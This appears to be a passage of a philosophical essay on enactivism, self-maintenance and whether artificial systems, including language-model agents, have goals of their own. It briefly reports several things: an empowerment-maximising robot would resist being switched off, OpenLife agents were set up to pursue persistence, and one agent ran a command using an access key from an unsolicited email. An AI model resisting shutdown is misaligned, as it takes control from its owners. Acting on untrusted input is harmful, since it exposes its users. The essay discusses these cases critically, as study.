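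3. The bacterium is adaptive, so it registers whether conditions are improving or worsening for its survival and changes its behaviour accordingly. The difference between help and harm now affects what the bacterium does, as well as what happens to it.
4. So some things are good or bad for the bacterium by its own standard. The standard is its continued existence, and the bacterium applies it by regulating itself.

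The first two steps are largely matters of biology. The third needs more care than it usually gets, even for the bacterium that enactivists often use as an example. In "Chemoreceptors in Bacteria" (1969), the biochemist Julius Adler reported that mutant *E. coli* unable to metabolise galactose still swam towards it, and that some chemicals the cells could use well did not attract them. In these experiments, the bacteria were responding to certain molecules binding to their receptors, whether or not those molecules benefited them.

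This doesn't refute step 3, because *E. coli* also has a receptor that responds to changes in the cell's own energy production, and a cell that uses it does register something about its own condition. But swimming up a gradient isn't enough to show adaptivity. The ordinary sugar receptor looks more like a mechanism that evolution has fitted to conditions in which sugar is usually nourishing. An enactivist can say that the mutant makes a mistake when it swims towards useless galactose, but the mutant never detects the mistake, so it doesn't itself apply the standard by which it is mistaken.

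### From effect to norm

Step 4 moves from facts about what a bacterium does to a claim about what is good for it. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, argue that enactivists haven't justified this move. Their main example is a candle flame. The flame goes out if combustion stops, so it is precarious. Oxygen keeps it alight, carbon dioxide doesn't, and the colour of the wallpaper makes no difference. Its heat also melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it. Yet nobody thinks that the flame values oxygen, so a system can interact selectively with what sustains it without having a point of view. Villalobos and Ward also give everyday examples of selective interaction. The water in a mug takes up material from the tea leaves but not from the tea bag, and the fabric of a chair responds to the sitter's weight but not their hair colour.

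Enactivists often answer that organisms are different because their processes form a closed loop. A bacterium's movements change what it senses, and what it senses changes its movements. Villalobos and Ward reply that a loop cannot supply direction because, unlike an arrow, it has no beginning, no end and nothing it points at. The sugar solution is one link among others in the bacterium's loop. An observer can describe the loop as starting with sensation and ending with movement, or the reverse, and both descriptions are equally faithful to it.

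They take this point from Maturana, who never changed his mind as Varela did. Maturana denied that a closed system can distinguish inside from outside by its own operation. He also rejected the idea that organisms govern themselves while machines are controlled from outside. Pressing the button on a tape recorder starts the tape, but the recorder's construction determines what happens next. Likewise, a cell's structure determines what happens when it absorbs a molecule of sugar. In this sense every physical system determines its own changes, so self-determination can't be what gives living things purposes.

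The argument about circles proves less than Villalobos and Ward suggest. A loop through the environment may have no natural starting point, but one part of it can still make and repair itself while another part doesn't. The bacterium builds its membrane but not the surrounding water. An enactivist can therefore distinguish organism from environment by the cell's chemistry, even if the pattern of sensing and moving shows no such difference.

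The candle is a more serious difficulty, though it doesn't reach step 3. Villalobos and Ward set adaptivity aside, so their paper doesn't directly answer Di Paolo. A candle flame doesn't detect that oxygen is running low and respond, but engineers could easily build one that does. Many gas heaters have a small flame that warms a sensor, which holds the gas valve open. If the flame dies, the sensor cools and the valve shuts. With a slightly more elaborate controller, a weakening flame would open the valve further before it went out. That flame would be precarious, some events would help it, and the system would register and correct a drift towards breakdown.

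Di Paolo could exclude the heater because the flame doesn't make the valve, the sensor or the controller. In a bacterium, the network that regulates also produces itself. This difference explains why enactivists want both autopoiesis and adaptivity. But Villalobos and Ward's general question still applies: if neither closed organisation nor selective interaction creates a norm alone, why does adding further conditions create one?

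Much depends on how strong a norm the argument needs. A bacterium needs sugar to survive, just as a flame needs oxygen to stay alight. To conclude that sugar is good for the bacterium, we have to treat its survival as a standard and not just as one possible outcome. Enactivists can reply that this choice of standard is at least not arbitrary, since the bacterium's own parts and processes exist only because the bacterium has met it so far. That seems right, and the same can't be said of 20 °C as the standard for a thermostat. But it doesn't show that survival matters to the bacterium as it does to a frightened person. Barrett's verdict on the literature is similar, that adaptivity clarifies how self-maintenance is connected with making sense of the world but leaves the ambiguity about value unresolved.

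### Evolution and self-sacrifice

Another theory, which many philosophers of biology accept, bases biological norms on history. According to this selected-effects account, a trait's function is whatever it did in the past that led natural selection to preserve it. Hearts are for pumping because ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more descendants. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't their function because selection didn't preserve them for it.

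Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, defend an alternative based on the organism's present organisation. The liver, lungs and veins can maintain themselves only if the heart pumps, and the heart can maintain itself only if they work too. This mutual reliance determines what each part is supposed to do, and even how fast. For example, someone who hasn't breathed for two minutes needs to breathe faster than someone who has been breathing normally. On this view, unlike on the selected-effects account, the first living cell could have had functions although it had no ancestors.

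Cases of self-sacrifice support the historical account. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upstream, spawn and die. Some strains of *E. coli* have mechanisms that kill or disable an infected cell before a virus can multiply in it, which protects neighbouring bacteria that are often close relatives. In each case the organism's own machinery kills or disables it. This behaviour is a failure if the standard is the organism's continued existence, but a biologist who knows the evolutionary history would say that the machinery worked as it should.

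An enactivist could reply that the self that maintains itself is sometimes the hive, the colony or the family line. But the enactivist would then have to say which of these is the relevant self, and a family line has no membrane. In *What is Agency?* (2023), Virenque and Mossio, who work within the theory of biological autonomy, name the relation between agency and evolution as one of that theory's main challenges.

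Weber and Varela denied that they were talking about mere survival. They quoted Jonas's remark that if permanence were all that mattered, life should never have begun. A stone outlasts any bacterium. For Jonas the question was what lasts, and a living thing tries to continue as the particular form of life it is. This helps with the doorstop because it explains why lasting longest isn't the same as doing best, but it helps less with the infected bacterium, which doesn't continue in any form.

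### Habits that maintain themselves

Human goals raise a different problem for the argument, because some of them don't serve survival. A composer may spend ten years on an opera without living any longer for it. Someone on hunger strike acts against the needs of metabolism, and does so for a reason. If all norms came from staying alive, the opera would be pointless and the hunger strike would be a malfunction.

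Barandiaran and Rama respond that habits maintain themselves too, as metabolism does. They compare a habit to a river that deepens the channel guiding it. Each time a person performs a habitual action, changes in the brain and muscles make it easier to perform again. People also arrange their surroundings to suit their habits, as when a smoker puts an ashtray by the armchair.

Barandiaran and Rama say that a single habit of this kind resembles a parasite more than a proper subject. They think an identity forms when many habits come to depend on one another. A cook's way of holding a knife depends on how she stands, her timing depends on both, and her plans for the evening depend on all three. An action can then be good or bad for the whole set of habits. A new way of cutting may be faster but spoil her timing, even though it makes no difference to her chances of survival. The composer's long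 hours and the hunger striker's refusal to eat can likewise succeed or fail by the standards of a way of life.

Barandiaran and Rama also set minimum requirements for goal-directed behaviour. The agent must start an action in relation to a goal, adjust it when something gets in the way, and end it appropriately, whether by recognising success, persisting or giving up. They apply these requirements to an experiment by the psychologist Jean Piaget, in which an adult repeatedly hides a toy in place A and a baby finds it there. The adult then hides the toy in place B while the baby watches, but the baby still reaches for A. Barandiaran and Rama argue that the baby meets their requirements and makes the mistake because it fails to coordinate its goals with its established ways of acting.

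The experiment shows why they need the web. Reaching for A succeeds by the standard of the habit itself, because each reach makes the habit a little stronger. It is a mistake only in relation to the baby's search for the toy. So maintaining a pattern of behaviour isn't enough to produce the right standard. The pattern has to belong to a larger organisation that can be harmed when one part dominates, and it isn't obvious how to measure whether such an organisation is doing well. For example, a gambler's habits may support one another very effectively while they ruin the gambler's life.

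This reply lets the theory account for the hunger strike, but it weakens the theory's link with life. Barandiaran and Rama say that webs of habits are distinct from metabolism, but supported by it, embedded in it and useful to it. But supporting something isn't enough to give it norms. The hunger striker's heart supports the strike by pumping blood to the brain, but the strike doesn't get its standards from the heart. If a web of habits generates standards by maintaining itself, the argument doesn't explain why the body that supports it must be alive. An enactivist who still wants to require a living body needs a separate reason, perhaps that only a body at risk of dying can give habits anything to lose. But that would bring back the original problem, because the hunger striker's indifference to this risk was the reason the theory needed a new source of norms.

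The concession is especially important for claims about machines. No present computer qualifies if metabolism is required, but if self-maintaining patterns of activity are enough, researchers have to examine how a particular machine's activity is organised. In 2009 Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed three general conditions for agency that don't mention metabolism by name.

### The free energy principle

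The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed a mathematical description of self-maintenance called the free energy principle. In "Life as We Know It" (2013), he argued that a very general class of systems will appear to preserve themselves by modelling their surroundings, and he called this a simple form of autopoiesis.

A living thing stays within a small range of the conditions it could be in. A fish is usually in water, and a human body is usually near 37 °C. Friston measures how unusual a sensory reading is by its surprise, the negative logarithm of its probability. If a bacterium's receptors register high sugar 80 per cent of the time, a high reading has a surprise of 0.32 bits and a low one 2.32 bits. An organism that keeps its average surprise low tends to stay in its usual conditions.

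The organism can't calculate surprise directly, because that would require adding up every possible cause of the reading. It can, however, reduce a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise:

$$F = -\log p(s) + D\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x \mid s)\big)$$

The first term is the surprise of the reading $s$. The second is the distance between $q(x)$, the organism's implicit belief about the hidden causes $x$, and the belief that the reading justifies. This distance is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. The organism can lower $F$ by improving its belief or by acting to get a less surprising reading, for example by swimming towards sugar.

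Applying the principle requires separating the system from its surroundings. Friston does this with a Markov blanket, a set of variables through which all influence between inside and outside passes. Once the state of the blanket is known, the outside gives no further information about the inside. The usual example is a cell's membrane, with its receptors and channels.

Some researchers have treated this as the mathematics that autopoiesis always lacked. But in "Laying Down a Forking Path" (2022), the leading enactivists Di Paolo, Thompson and Randall Beer argued that the two theories conflict. A Markov blanket is a statistical relation between variables, and a modeller can find one around things that don't produce their own boundaries, such as a doorstop. An autopoietic system has to produce its own boundary and would fall apart if it didn't.

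They also objected that the standard mathematics assumes a settled set of conditions to which the system keeps returning. Organisms change what is normal for them, as when a tadpole that needs water to breathe becomes a frog that can drown. Enactivists want to explain how a living thing alters its own needs over its history, which a theory that starts with a fixed list of usual states leaves out. Friston and colleagues have since published a version based on whole paths through time, which doesn't need the system to settle. That weakens the second objection, but the new version still doesn't distinguish things that make themselves from things that merely move.

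Another problem with the principle as an account of norms is that what is usual for an organism isn't always good for it. Someone with a chronic illness may spend most of each day in pain, so the pain is unsurprising, but it still isn't healthy. Supporters can answer that the relevant probabilities describe a healthy member of the species instead of this person. But then the modeller has to decide what health is before applying the equation.

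## Artificial life: attempts to build self-maintaining agents

It is hard to say how much of a bacterium's behaviour comes from its own organisation, because nobody designed it. Researchers in artificial life know what they put into their systems, so they can check what keeps itself going without their help and ask whether anything in the result counts as the system's own goal.

### A membrane that repairs itself

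The computer model that Varela, Maturana and Uribe published in 1974 has three kinds of particle on a two-dimensional grid. Most are substrate, the raw material. A catalyst turns substrate into links, and links can join up into a membrane. The particles move about at random and follow three rules:

1. When two substrate particles are beside the catalyst, they can combine into one link. This does not use up the catalyst.
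2. Neighbouring links can bond, each with at most two others, so they form chains. A chain can close into a ring.
3. Any link, bonded or free, can break down into two substrate particles.

Battle writes the rules as chemical reactions. With $K$ for the catalyst, $S$ for substrate and $L$ for a link, production and decay are

$$K + 2S \rightarrow K + L \qquad\qquad L \rightarrow 2S$$

Substrate can pass through a chain of links, but the catalyst and other links cannot. Once a ring closes around the catalyst, substrate keeps entering and the new links stay inside. When a link in the ring decays, a free link inside can drift into the gap and bond with the links on either side.

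The ring would not last long without these repairs. If it has 12 links, and each has a 1 per cent chance of decaying at each step, the chance that all 12 survive 50 steps is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 1 in 400. The catalyst makes the links that form the membrane, and the membrane keeps spare links close enough to mend it.

The catalyst is a weak point in the claim that the model is autopoietic. No rule creates or destroys a catalyst, so the network depends on a component that the programmers supplied and that never wears out. Battle also points out that, in Maturana and Varela's theory, an autopoietic system is alive only if it produces itself in physical space, which a simulated cell does not do.

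A gap in the membrane closes because free links happen to be moving around nearby. The gap does not attract links or speed up their production, so it would be a stretch to call repair the model's goal. This would not have troubled Maturana and Varela, who at the time denied that even living cells have purposes.

### The missing rule

More than twenty years later, Barry McMullin tried to rebuild the model with newer software and found significant discrepancies between the algorithm in the 1974 paper and the results printed with it (McMullin 1997). McMullin and Varela (1997) then examined unpublished source code for an early version of the program and found an interaction that the 1974 paper had left out. This interaction, which they called chain-based bond inhibition, stops a free link from bonding while the link is next to an existing chain.

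Without this rule, the free links inside the membrane soon bond with one another, so they can no longer drift into the gap and repair it when part of the membrane decays. With the rule, self-repairing membranes formed spontaneously in the new version and persisted. McMullin and Varela used the case to argue that researchers should publish their complete software along with their results.

The self-repair is still real with the correction, since a living cell also relies on properties of lipids that it does not determine. But the correction shows how much the outcome depended on the details of the chemistry, because the three rules listed above are not enough on their own, even though they seem to be.

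### The glider

The computer scientist Randall Beer looked for self-maintenance in the Game of Life, whose rules were not written for that purpose. The game, invented by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other cells are off at the next step.

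A glider is a pattern of five "on" cells in a three-by-three block. After four steps the same pattern reappears one square further along a diagonal. The cells of the grid stay where they are, and the pattern keeps re-creating itself in new ones. In *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004), Beer proposed the glider as a minimal model of autopoiesis. He counted the "off" cells around the pattern as part of it, since the glider would break up if they were on, and they also give it a boundary.

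Maturana and Varela used the phrase "cognitive domain" for all the interactions a system can undergo without losing its identity. Despite the word "cognitive", the term doesn't imply any thinking. For most living things nobody could list the whole domain, but Beer (2014) did so for the glider in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*. The 24 cells immediately around the glider can each be on or off, which gives 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible surroundings. Beer worked out what each would do to the glider at the next step.

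A glider survives in only 93,788 of its possible surroundings. It alternates between two shapes as it travels, which Beer called the wedge and the rocket. The wedge survives in 72,440 surroundings and the rocket in only 22,496, with 1,148 in common. The surroundings a glider can survive fall into six classes according to how they change it. Some leave it on its course, some reverse it and others reflect it. Two surroundings that look quite different to us can belong to the same class, in which case the glider responds to both in the same way.

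Beer called the surroundings a glider can survive "good" for it and the others "bad", and pointed out that these categories would not exist without gliders. He also questioned Di Paolo's view that autopoiesis provides only an all-or-nothing standard. Each change of shape alters what the glider can survive next, so Beer thought even non-fatal encounters amount to different valuations of its situation.

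This seems to credit the glider with too much. It is safer as a wedge than as a rocket, but it does nothing to become or remain a wedge. Similarly, a person asleep in a field is safer than one asleep on a railway line, though neither is evaluating anything.

The glider in the Game of Life is more useful for showing where limits can come from. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul distinguish limits imposed by a modeller from those that arise from the system itself. The 45° limit at which the homeostat's relays closed was imposed. The rules of the Game of Life don't specify when a glider dies, and Beer and colleagues derived its limits from the network of processes that regenerates it. They say they are the first to do this for any such system.

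Even so, the glider's limits depended on one decision by an observer. Beer and colleagues counted a glider as dead if anything disrupted its organisation, however briefly, and the limits would have been different if they had allowed it to break up and re-form immediately. They also found that the glider can't detect some of the more distant cells that help determine its limits. A system may not need to sense its limits directly, because in other models they cite, an agent stays alive by responding to a substitute for the variables that matter, but the glider doesn't regulate itself that way either.

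The glider is also precarious in a different way from a living cell. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, use it to distinguish three kinds of fragility, which they call systemic, processual and thermodynamic. Almost any disturbance destroys a glider, yet in an empty grid it would continue forever without food. A bacterium tolerates a good deal of disturbance, but while active it starves if it isn't fed.

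### Robots with their eyes swapped

Unlike the glider, Di Paolo's robots had behaviour directed at staying within their limits, but he set those limits, whereas the glider's are its own. In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), he sought to bring Ashby's ideas about adaptation into robotics. People who wear goggles that invert their vision are clumsy at first, but can learn to get about again after some days. Di Paolo asked whether a simulated robot could recover in a similar way without having met the problem before.

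The robots had to find a series of lights. A small neural network controlled each robot, and Di Paolo applied Ashby's ultrastability to the individual neurons. When a neuron's activity went outside set limits, nearby connections changed according to rules, rather than at random, until the activity was back within the limits.

Di Paolo produced the networks through artificial evolution, in which a program tests many variants, keeps the better ones and alters them slightly for the next round. Robots counted as better if they reached the lights over long periods while keeping their neurons within limits.

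Di Paolo then swapped left and right in the robots' vision. A robot that turns towards the brighter side now turns away from the light, and the further it turns, the worse the error gets. At first the robots could no longer find lights. In most cases this also pushed neurons out of bounds, so their connections started to change. After a long period of failure, the robots adapted and approached lights again. They also eventually recovered when he made radical changes to the strength of their sensors or motors.

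The recovery is impressive because nothing in the network represented the swap of left and right. But Di Paolo called the results preliminary and said they left a series of questions unsolved. The qualification "in most cases" also matters, because if a swap leaves every neuron's activity within its stable range, the robot's connections don't change, however badly it is doing.

The robot's neurons could also return to within their limits while it sat in a dark corner. Keeping neural activity within limits and finding lights are separate abilities, which went together because Di Paolo had selected robots that did both. If either is the robot's own goal, it is keeping activity within limits, because the changes start when activity leaves those limits and stop when it returns. But a neuron that goes outside its limits does not die, and the robot doesn't need light to keep running. Light-seeking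 was Di Paolo's goal, and he also chose the internal standard that evolution tied it to.

### Designing for a goal you can't put in

In the 1990s many roboticists adopted embodied AI, the approach of building simple robots that deal directly with the world instead of planning with an internal description of it. One of its accepted design principles was that a robot needs a value system to register whether an action was good or bad. In *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009), Froese and Ziemke objected that the designer could supply these values. The robot's actions would then matter to the designer, but there would be no reason to think they mattered to the robot.

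They proposed two further principles. An enactive agent must generate its own identity as a system, at some level of description, and it must be able to regulate its interactions with its surroundings in relation to a limit on what it can survive. These principles correspond to self-production and adaptivity in the argument for intrinsic norms. Di Paolo's robots partly meet the second principle but don't generate themselves, while the glider arguably does generate itself but doesn't regulate anything.

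A designer can't simply install an identity that the system is supposed to generate. Froese and Ziemke proposed instead that designers set up conditions in which a self-maintaining agent might form. The 1974 model is roughly an example, since its programmers wrote the rules of the simulated chemistry and the membrane assembled itself. But systems that form this way tend to be very simple, and nobody can direct them to do useful work.

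Progress since then has been slow. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, acknowledge that physically self-producing agents have proved difficult to build. They describe Di Paolo's alternative, in which a pattern of sensing and moving, rather than a body, sustains itself. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, returned to the robots with swapped vision and asked whether a habit could count as an identity in its own right. This approach makes the engineering much easier but weakens the requirement, because a robot with a self-sustaining habit can still be stored for a year without harm.

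### Empowerment

If a designer must write down an objective, perhaps it could be one that refers to nothing outside the agent. Empowerment is the best-developed candidate. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses:

$$\mathcal{E}(s_t) = \max_{p(a_t)} I(A_t; S_{t+1} \mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the agent's present situation, $A_t$ its next action and $S_{t+1}$ what it will sense afterwards. $I$ is mutual information, as in Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, but here between the action and the sensation. The "max" means we try every probability distribution over the actions, $p(a_t)$, and keep the highest result. The agent doesn't have to choose its actions with those probabilities, because empowerment measures what it could bring about, whatever it does.

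A hypothetical robot on a tiled floor can stay put or move one tile north, south, east or west, and it can always sense which tile it is on. In the middle of the room, its five actions lead to five different readings, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and have the same result as staying put, which leaves three readings and 1.58 bits. If someone switches the robot off, nothing it could choose makes any difference, and its empowerment is zero.

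Unreliable sensors also reduce empowerment. A robot with two actions has an empowerment of 1 bit if it always senses correctly which result it produced. If it senses the wrong result one time in ten, its empowerment falls to 0.53 bits.

A robot that maximises empowerment will leave a corner without being told that corners are bad, because it prefers situations in which it has more options. Guckelsberger and Salge argue in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* that this gives an agent a value function intrinsic enough to satisfy Froese and Ziemke. The formula specifies no task, works for any body, and requires only the agent's knowledge of how its actions affect its sensors.

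Guckelsberger and Salge also connect empowerment with survival. A robot's energy level is an imperfect guide to whether it can keep itself going, because it can be switched off with a full battery. Switching it off always reduces its empowerment to zero, so they treat zero empowerment as a kind of death. They add that empowerment can warn of danger. A robot crossing a narrow bridge in a high wind is equally intact in the middle and at the edge, but at the edge it is more likely to be blown off and lose all its options. In an earlier simulation by Guckelsberger and Polani, agents that maximised empowerment survived when energy was scarce.

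Empowerment is less closely tied to survival than this suggests. Someone who faints can't act on anything for a minute, yet usually recovers without help. The formula above also covers only one step, so a robot with enough charge for two more moves has the same empowerment as one with a full battery. Including more steps solves this, but someone has to decide how many.

Guckelsberger and Salge conclude that empowerment-driven agents are autopoietic, but they concede that maximising empowerment doesn't make an agent's existence precarious, and that they have not shown that such an agent produces its own boundary. Precariousness and a self-produced boundary are two of the main things that autopoiesis was supposed to contribute. Like a thermostat set to regulate its own internal temperature, the agent has an objective that is about itself but doesn't come from its own organisation. A programmer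 chose the formula and the sensors and actions it applies to.

Guckelsberger and Salge point out that a robot maintaining its empowerment would still try to stop anyone from switching it off. They present this as a consequence of their definition of death, but it would be a serious drawback for the robot's owner.

### OpenLife: language-model agents on a budget

All these systems run in small worlds that a programmer specified completely. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) instead put language-model agents on the ordinary internet and gave them no task except, in effect, to keep going. They deployed six agents and reported on about twelve weeks of activity, up to mid-June 2026. Two agents used Anthropic's Claude, two Google's Gemini, one OpenAI's GPT and one Gemma, a smaller model running locally.

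A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next. OpenLife starts each agent at intervals and gives it text files that describe who it is and how it should act. During and between sessions, other programs sort the agent's memories, suggest actions and propose changes to the files. What the agent writes in one session therefore affects how it behaves in the next.

Every call to the model costs money, which comes out of the agent's budget. Masumori and colleagues call this its metabolism and treat running out as death. (Two of them had earlier studied language models short of energy in a simulation called Sugarscape.) One agent woke every five minutes through the night and spent most of its daily budget on waking up only to go back to sleep, so the researchers lengthened the interval. The agent then took the name "sami" and rewrote its self-description as a message to the next self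 to wake up.

#### What the researchers measured

Masumori and colleagues analysed about 10,500 chat messages and 70,000 turns of model output. They classed a message as a reaction if a person or another agent had written within the previous 15 minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise. Nearly all the messages were reactions at first, but the share of spontaneous messages later rose until they dominated.

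The rise came after the researchers changed the agents' instructions. The original software's instructions described the agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals and forbade it to pursue self-preservation or seek resources. In late April the researchers replaced this with a statement that the agents were artificial life, living in the real world. They accept that the change probably caused much of the rise and that they can't separate its effect from anything that emerged by itself. It would have helped to leave one or two agents with the old instructions for comparison.

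Masumori and colleagues also tested whether the agents became more distinct. They used a program to convert each agent's text into numbers representing its content, then measured how well the six agents' texts separated into clusters. Separation in the agents' unprompted text rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then stayed well above its starting level. In chat it stayed near zero. They note that this measures what the agents wrote about and did, so it isn't evidence of stable personalities. Some of the separation may also come from the four different models, although that alone wouldn't explain why it grew.

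The clearest result is financial. The agents started with a fixed balance of 600 dollars, and none earned enough to keep going before it ran out. From 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of 15 dollars a day. The first money any agent earned by itself came on day 85, when a stranger paid 5 dollars for a book of essays that sami had compiled and put on sale.

#### What maintained itself

The agents did maintain and revise the files and memories that made one session continuous with the next, and they changed their behaviour when money was short or a website blocked them. After one agent accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking the sender, the agents began recording how much to trust each contact.

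The agents did not maintain what they ran on. Companies trained the models and kept most of the servers going, while the researchers opened accounts, repaired failures and paid the bills. Masumori and colleagues say that they claim neither closure nor autopoiesis. The budget limit is also closer to the homeostat's 45° than to the glider's limits, because the researchers decided that an empty account would count as death. When the money ran out, they supplied more instead of treating the agents as dead. Even without more money, an agent's files would have stayed on the disk, and someone could have restarted it.

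So it would be wrong to say that the agents' activity kept them in existence, or that staying in existence was a goal they had produced by keeping themselves going. The researchers built the system around persistence and removed an instruction against pursuing it. The experiment was not designed to test whether the models already had some tendency to pursue persistence from their training.

The agents were not especially good at persisting, either. Masumori and colleagues report that a model that competently solves the problems it is given is markedly worse at finding the problems it would need to solve to support itself. This is partly because websites demand phone numbers and proof of being human, which makes it hard for a program to earn anything. But they also attribute the weakness to the agents' own design, and suggest adding an upper layer that would turn the general aim of staying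 in operation into specific tasks for the model.

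## Do language-model agents have goals of their own?

The OpenLife agents revised their own files and changed their behaviour when money ran short, but people kept their servers running and paid their bills. Whether a system like that has goals of its own depends partly on what counts as an agent. Enactivists have a definition that can apply to software as well as cells, because it doesn't mention life or metabolism.

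### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde compared definitions of agency from robotics, AI and philosophy and found that they shared the idea of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. They turned this idea into three conditions of agency: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

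A system has individuality if it determines its own boundary with its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them, whereas a bacterium makes its own membrane. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that agents can't get their boundaries from observers, because an observer is also an agent and would need another observer to mark it off, and so on without end. But this shows only that some agents must mark themselves off, not that all must.

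Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues require only that the system sometimes change the terms of its interaction with the environment, as a person does by diving off a cliff. They don't require it to supply most of the energy, because a gliding bird is acting even though the wind carries it. They also don't rely on measuring what influences what, because an observer can't always find the source that way. A person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move in much the same way except for a split second at the start.

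Normativity means that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system. Unlike a planet, which can't fail to obey the law of gravity, a bacterium can fail to find food. Enactivists say that this is a failure by the bacterium's own standard because the bacterium is precarious.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
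| Cell passively taking in water | Yes | No | Yes, if this helps the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose metabolism guides its swimming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In principle, something that isn't alive could meet all three conditions. On that basis, Tomczyk asks in *I Act Therefore I Live?* whether a person and a machine working together could be an autonomous agent.

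It is less clear how the definition applies to machines that learn. Barandiaran and colleagues wrote that a system which only optimises a function fixed from outside should not serve as a model of agency. Read strictly, that excludes most machine-learning systems before anyone has examined them individually. But they also accepted that some norms, such as social ones, come partly from outside. In those cases, the individual has to adopt the norm, act on it, and be affected in some way by its own success or failure.

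López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, find the 2009 account too permissive. They group it with Ashby's and object that flames, hurricanes and thermostats can also keep returning to a stable state. This seems unfair, because a thermostat doesn't produce itself and a flame doesn't regulate its interactions with its surroundings. They are more cautious about ruling machines out. They treat intrinsic purpose as one of several signs, and one that can't by itself separate every organism from every possible machine.

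### The case against language models

In *Transforming Agency* (2024; journal version 2025), Barandiaran and Almendros applied the three conditions to language models such as those behind ChatGPT and concluded that these models are not autonomous agents.

On individuality, they argue that people build and maintain a language model, and that the model's own activity does nothing to produce it. They find it hard even to say whether the system is the text passing through the network, the network itself, or the chips, which work the same way whatever they are calculating.

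On normativity, they argue that the model has nothing at stake and that its standard of error comes from the people who train it. It can often find mistakes in its earlier output if asked, but otherwise it continues without detecting them.

They consider the asymmetry condition partly met. A prompt starts the model, and afterwards the model retains no trace of what it did. They compare it to the main character of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. But each word the model produces becomes part of its next input, so its output can steer what it does later.

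If the model has no purposes, Barandiaran and Almendros need to explain why its output looks purposeful. They call the output purpose-structured because the model learned from text that people wrote for their own purposes. A model's plan for a trip, for example, puts booking the flight before packing because people's plans do. They also call the output purpose-bound because later training keeps it within limits that people find sensible. After "What is the cheapest flight to Lisbon?", another question would be a likely continuation, but training makes the model answer instead.

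Barandiaran and Almendros hold that truly purposeful behaviour also requires concern, throughout, for whether the goal is achieved. They don't offer a test for concern, but their distinction suggests one. An agent that merely reproduces the usual form of a plan should carry on with it even after the plan becomes useless. Suppose a strike closes Lisbon airport while the booking agent is comparing fares. If the agent reads the news, looks up flights to Porto and checks the trains from there, it is doing more than reproducing the form of a plan, whether or not it is concerned.

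### What has changed by late 2026

Three of the factual premises now look dated, at least for agents: that the system has no memory, that it merely reacts to prompts, and that it doesn't notice its errors. Barandiaran and Almendros knew that engineers were adding memory, planning, self-checking, tools and cooperation between models. They thought these additions could make a model less reactive without giving it individuality or norms.

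A model's weights still usually stay fixed while people use it, so the model alone retains nothing. But agents now save notes and files and read them again days or weeks later. The OpenLife agents' notes on whom to trust, for example, could affect what they did next. Barandiaran and Almendros can't easily dismiss such notes as not really memory, because they themselves say that the man in *Memento* uses his notes to regain the agency he lost.

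Agents may also work for hours or days on one request, choosing searches, commands and changes to files without anyone prompting them between steps. Something outside them still starts the work, but people's actions often have outside triggers too, such as an alarm clock. The 2009 definition allows an action to have an outside cause. It requires the system to change the terms of its interaction, and an agent does this when it finds that an airline's website is broken and writes to the airline instead.

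The claim about errors is also out of date. A programming agent commonly runs its own code, reads the error message and tries again. Its developers may have rewarded it for checking, or the surrounding program may prompt it to, but the user doesn't have to point out the mistake. Correcting errors matters a great deal in long tasks. Barandiaran and Almendros warned that small errors can add up to a disaster when no person is watching. If each step has a 98 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 50 steps in a task are right is only about 36 per cent. If the agent catches and corrects nine errors in ten, that chance rises to about 90 per cent.

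The paper left open whether language models could even operate as if they were agents. At the time, agents scored far below people on tests of this kind of work. By late 2026, such agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so language models can operate as if they were agents.

Language-model agents still lack self-production. An agent's work doesn't make or repair its chips or keep its weights in existence. Adding memory and tools even makes its boundary less clear. The booking agent may or may not include its notes, its web browser and a second model that checks its work, and engineers draw the line wherever it suits them. On the enactivist account, this counts against the agent, because an individual is supposed to determine its own boundary through its activity.

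An agent's objectives also still come from training and from the instructions of companies and users. But Barandiaran and Almendros go too far when they say that an external error function drives the model's operation. That function is absent while the agent is, for example, booking a flight, and the agent acts on what the network learned.

Suppose an agent was trained to buy the cheapest suitable ticket, and that ticket was always at the top of the list during training. A network that had learned to pick the top ticket would have scored perfectly, but it would later buy expensive tickets from any website that sorts by departure time. Enactivists contrast goals that people impose with goals that a system generates by maintaining itself. Picking the top ticket is neither kind of goal, since it came from training without any designer choosing it. Alignment researchers worry about such cases.

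### Reinforcement learning and the source of reward

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) separate two questions about norms: whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether the standard it uses comes from the system itself. They argue that reinforcement learning, which Sutton helped found, is closer to enactivism than the rest of AI is.

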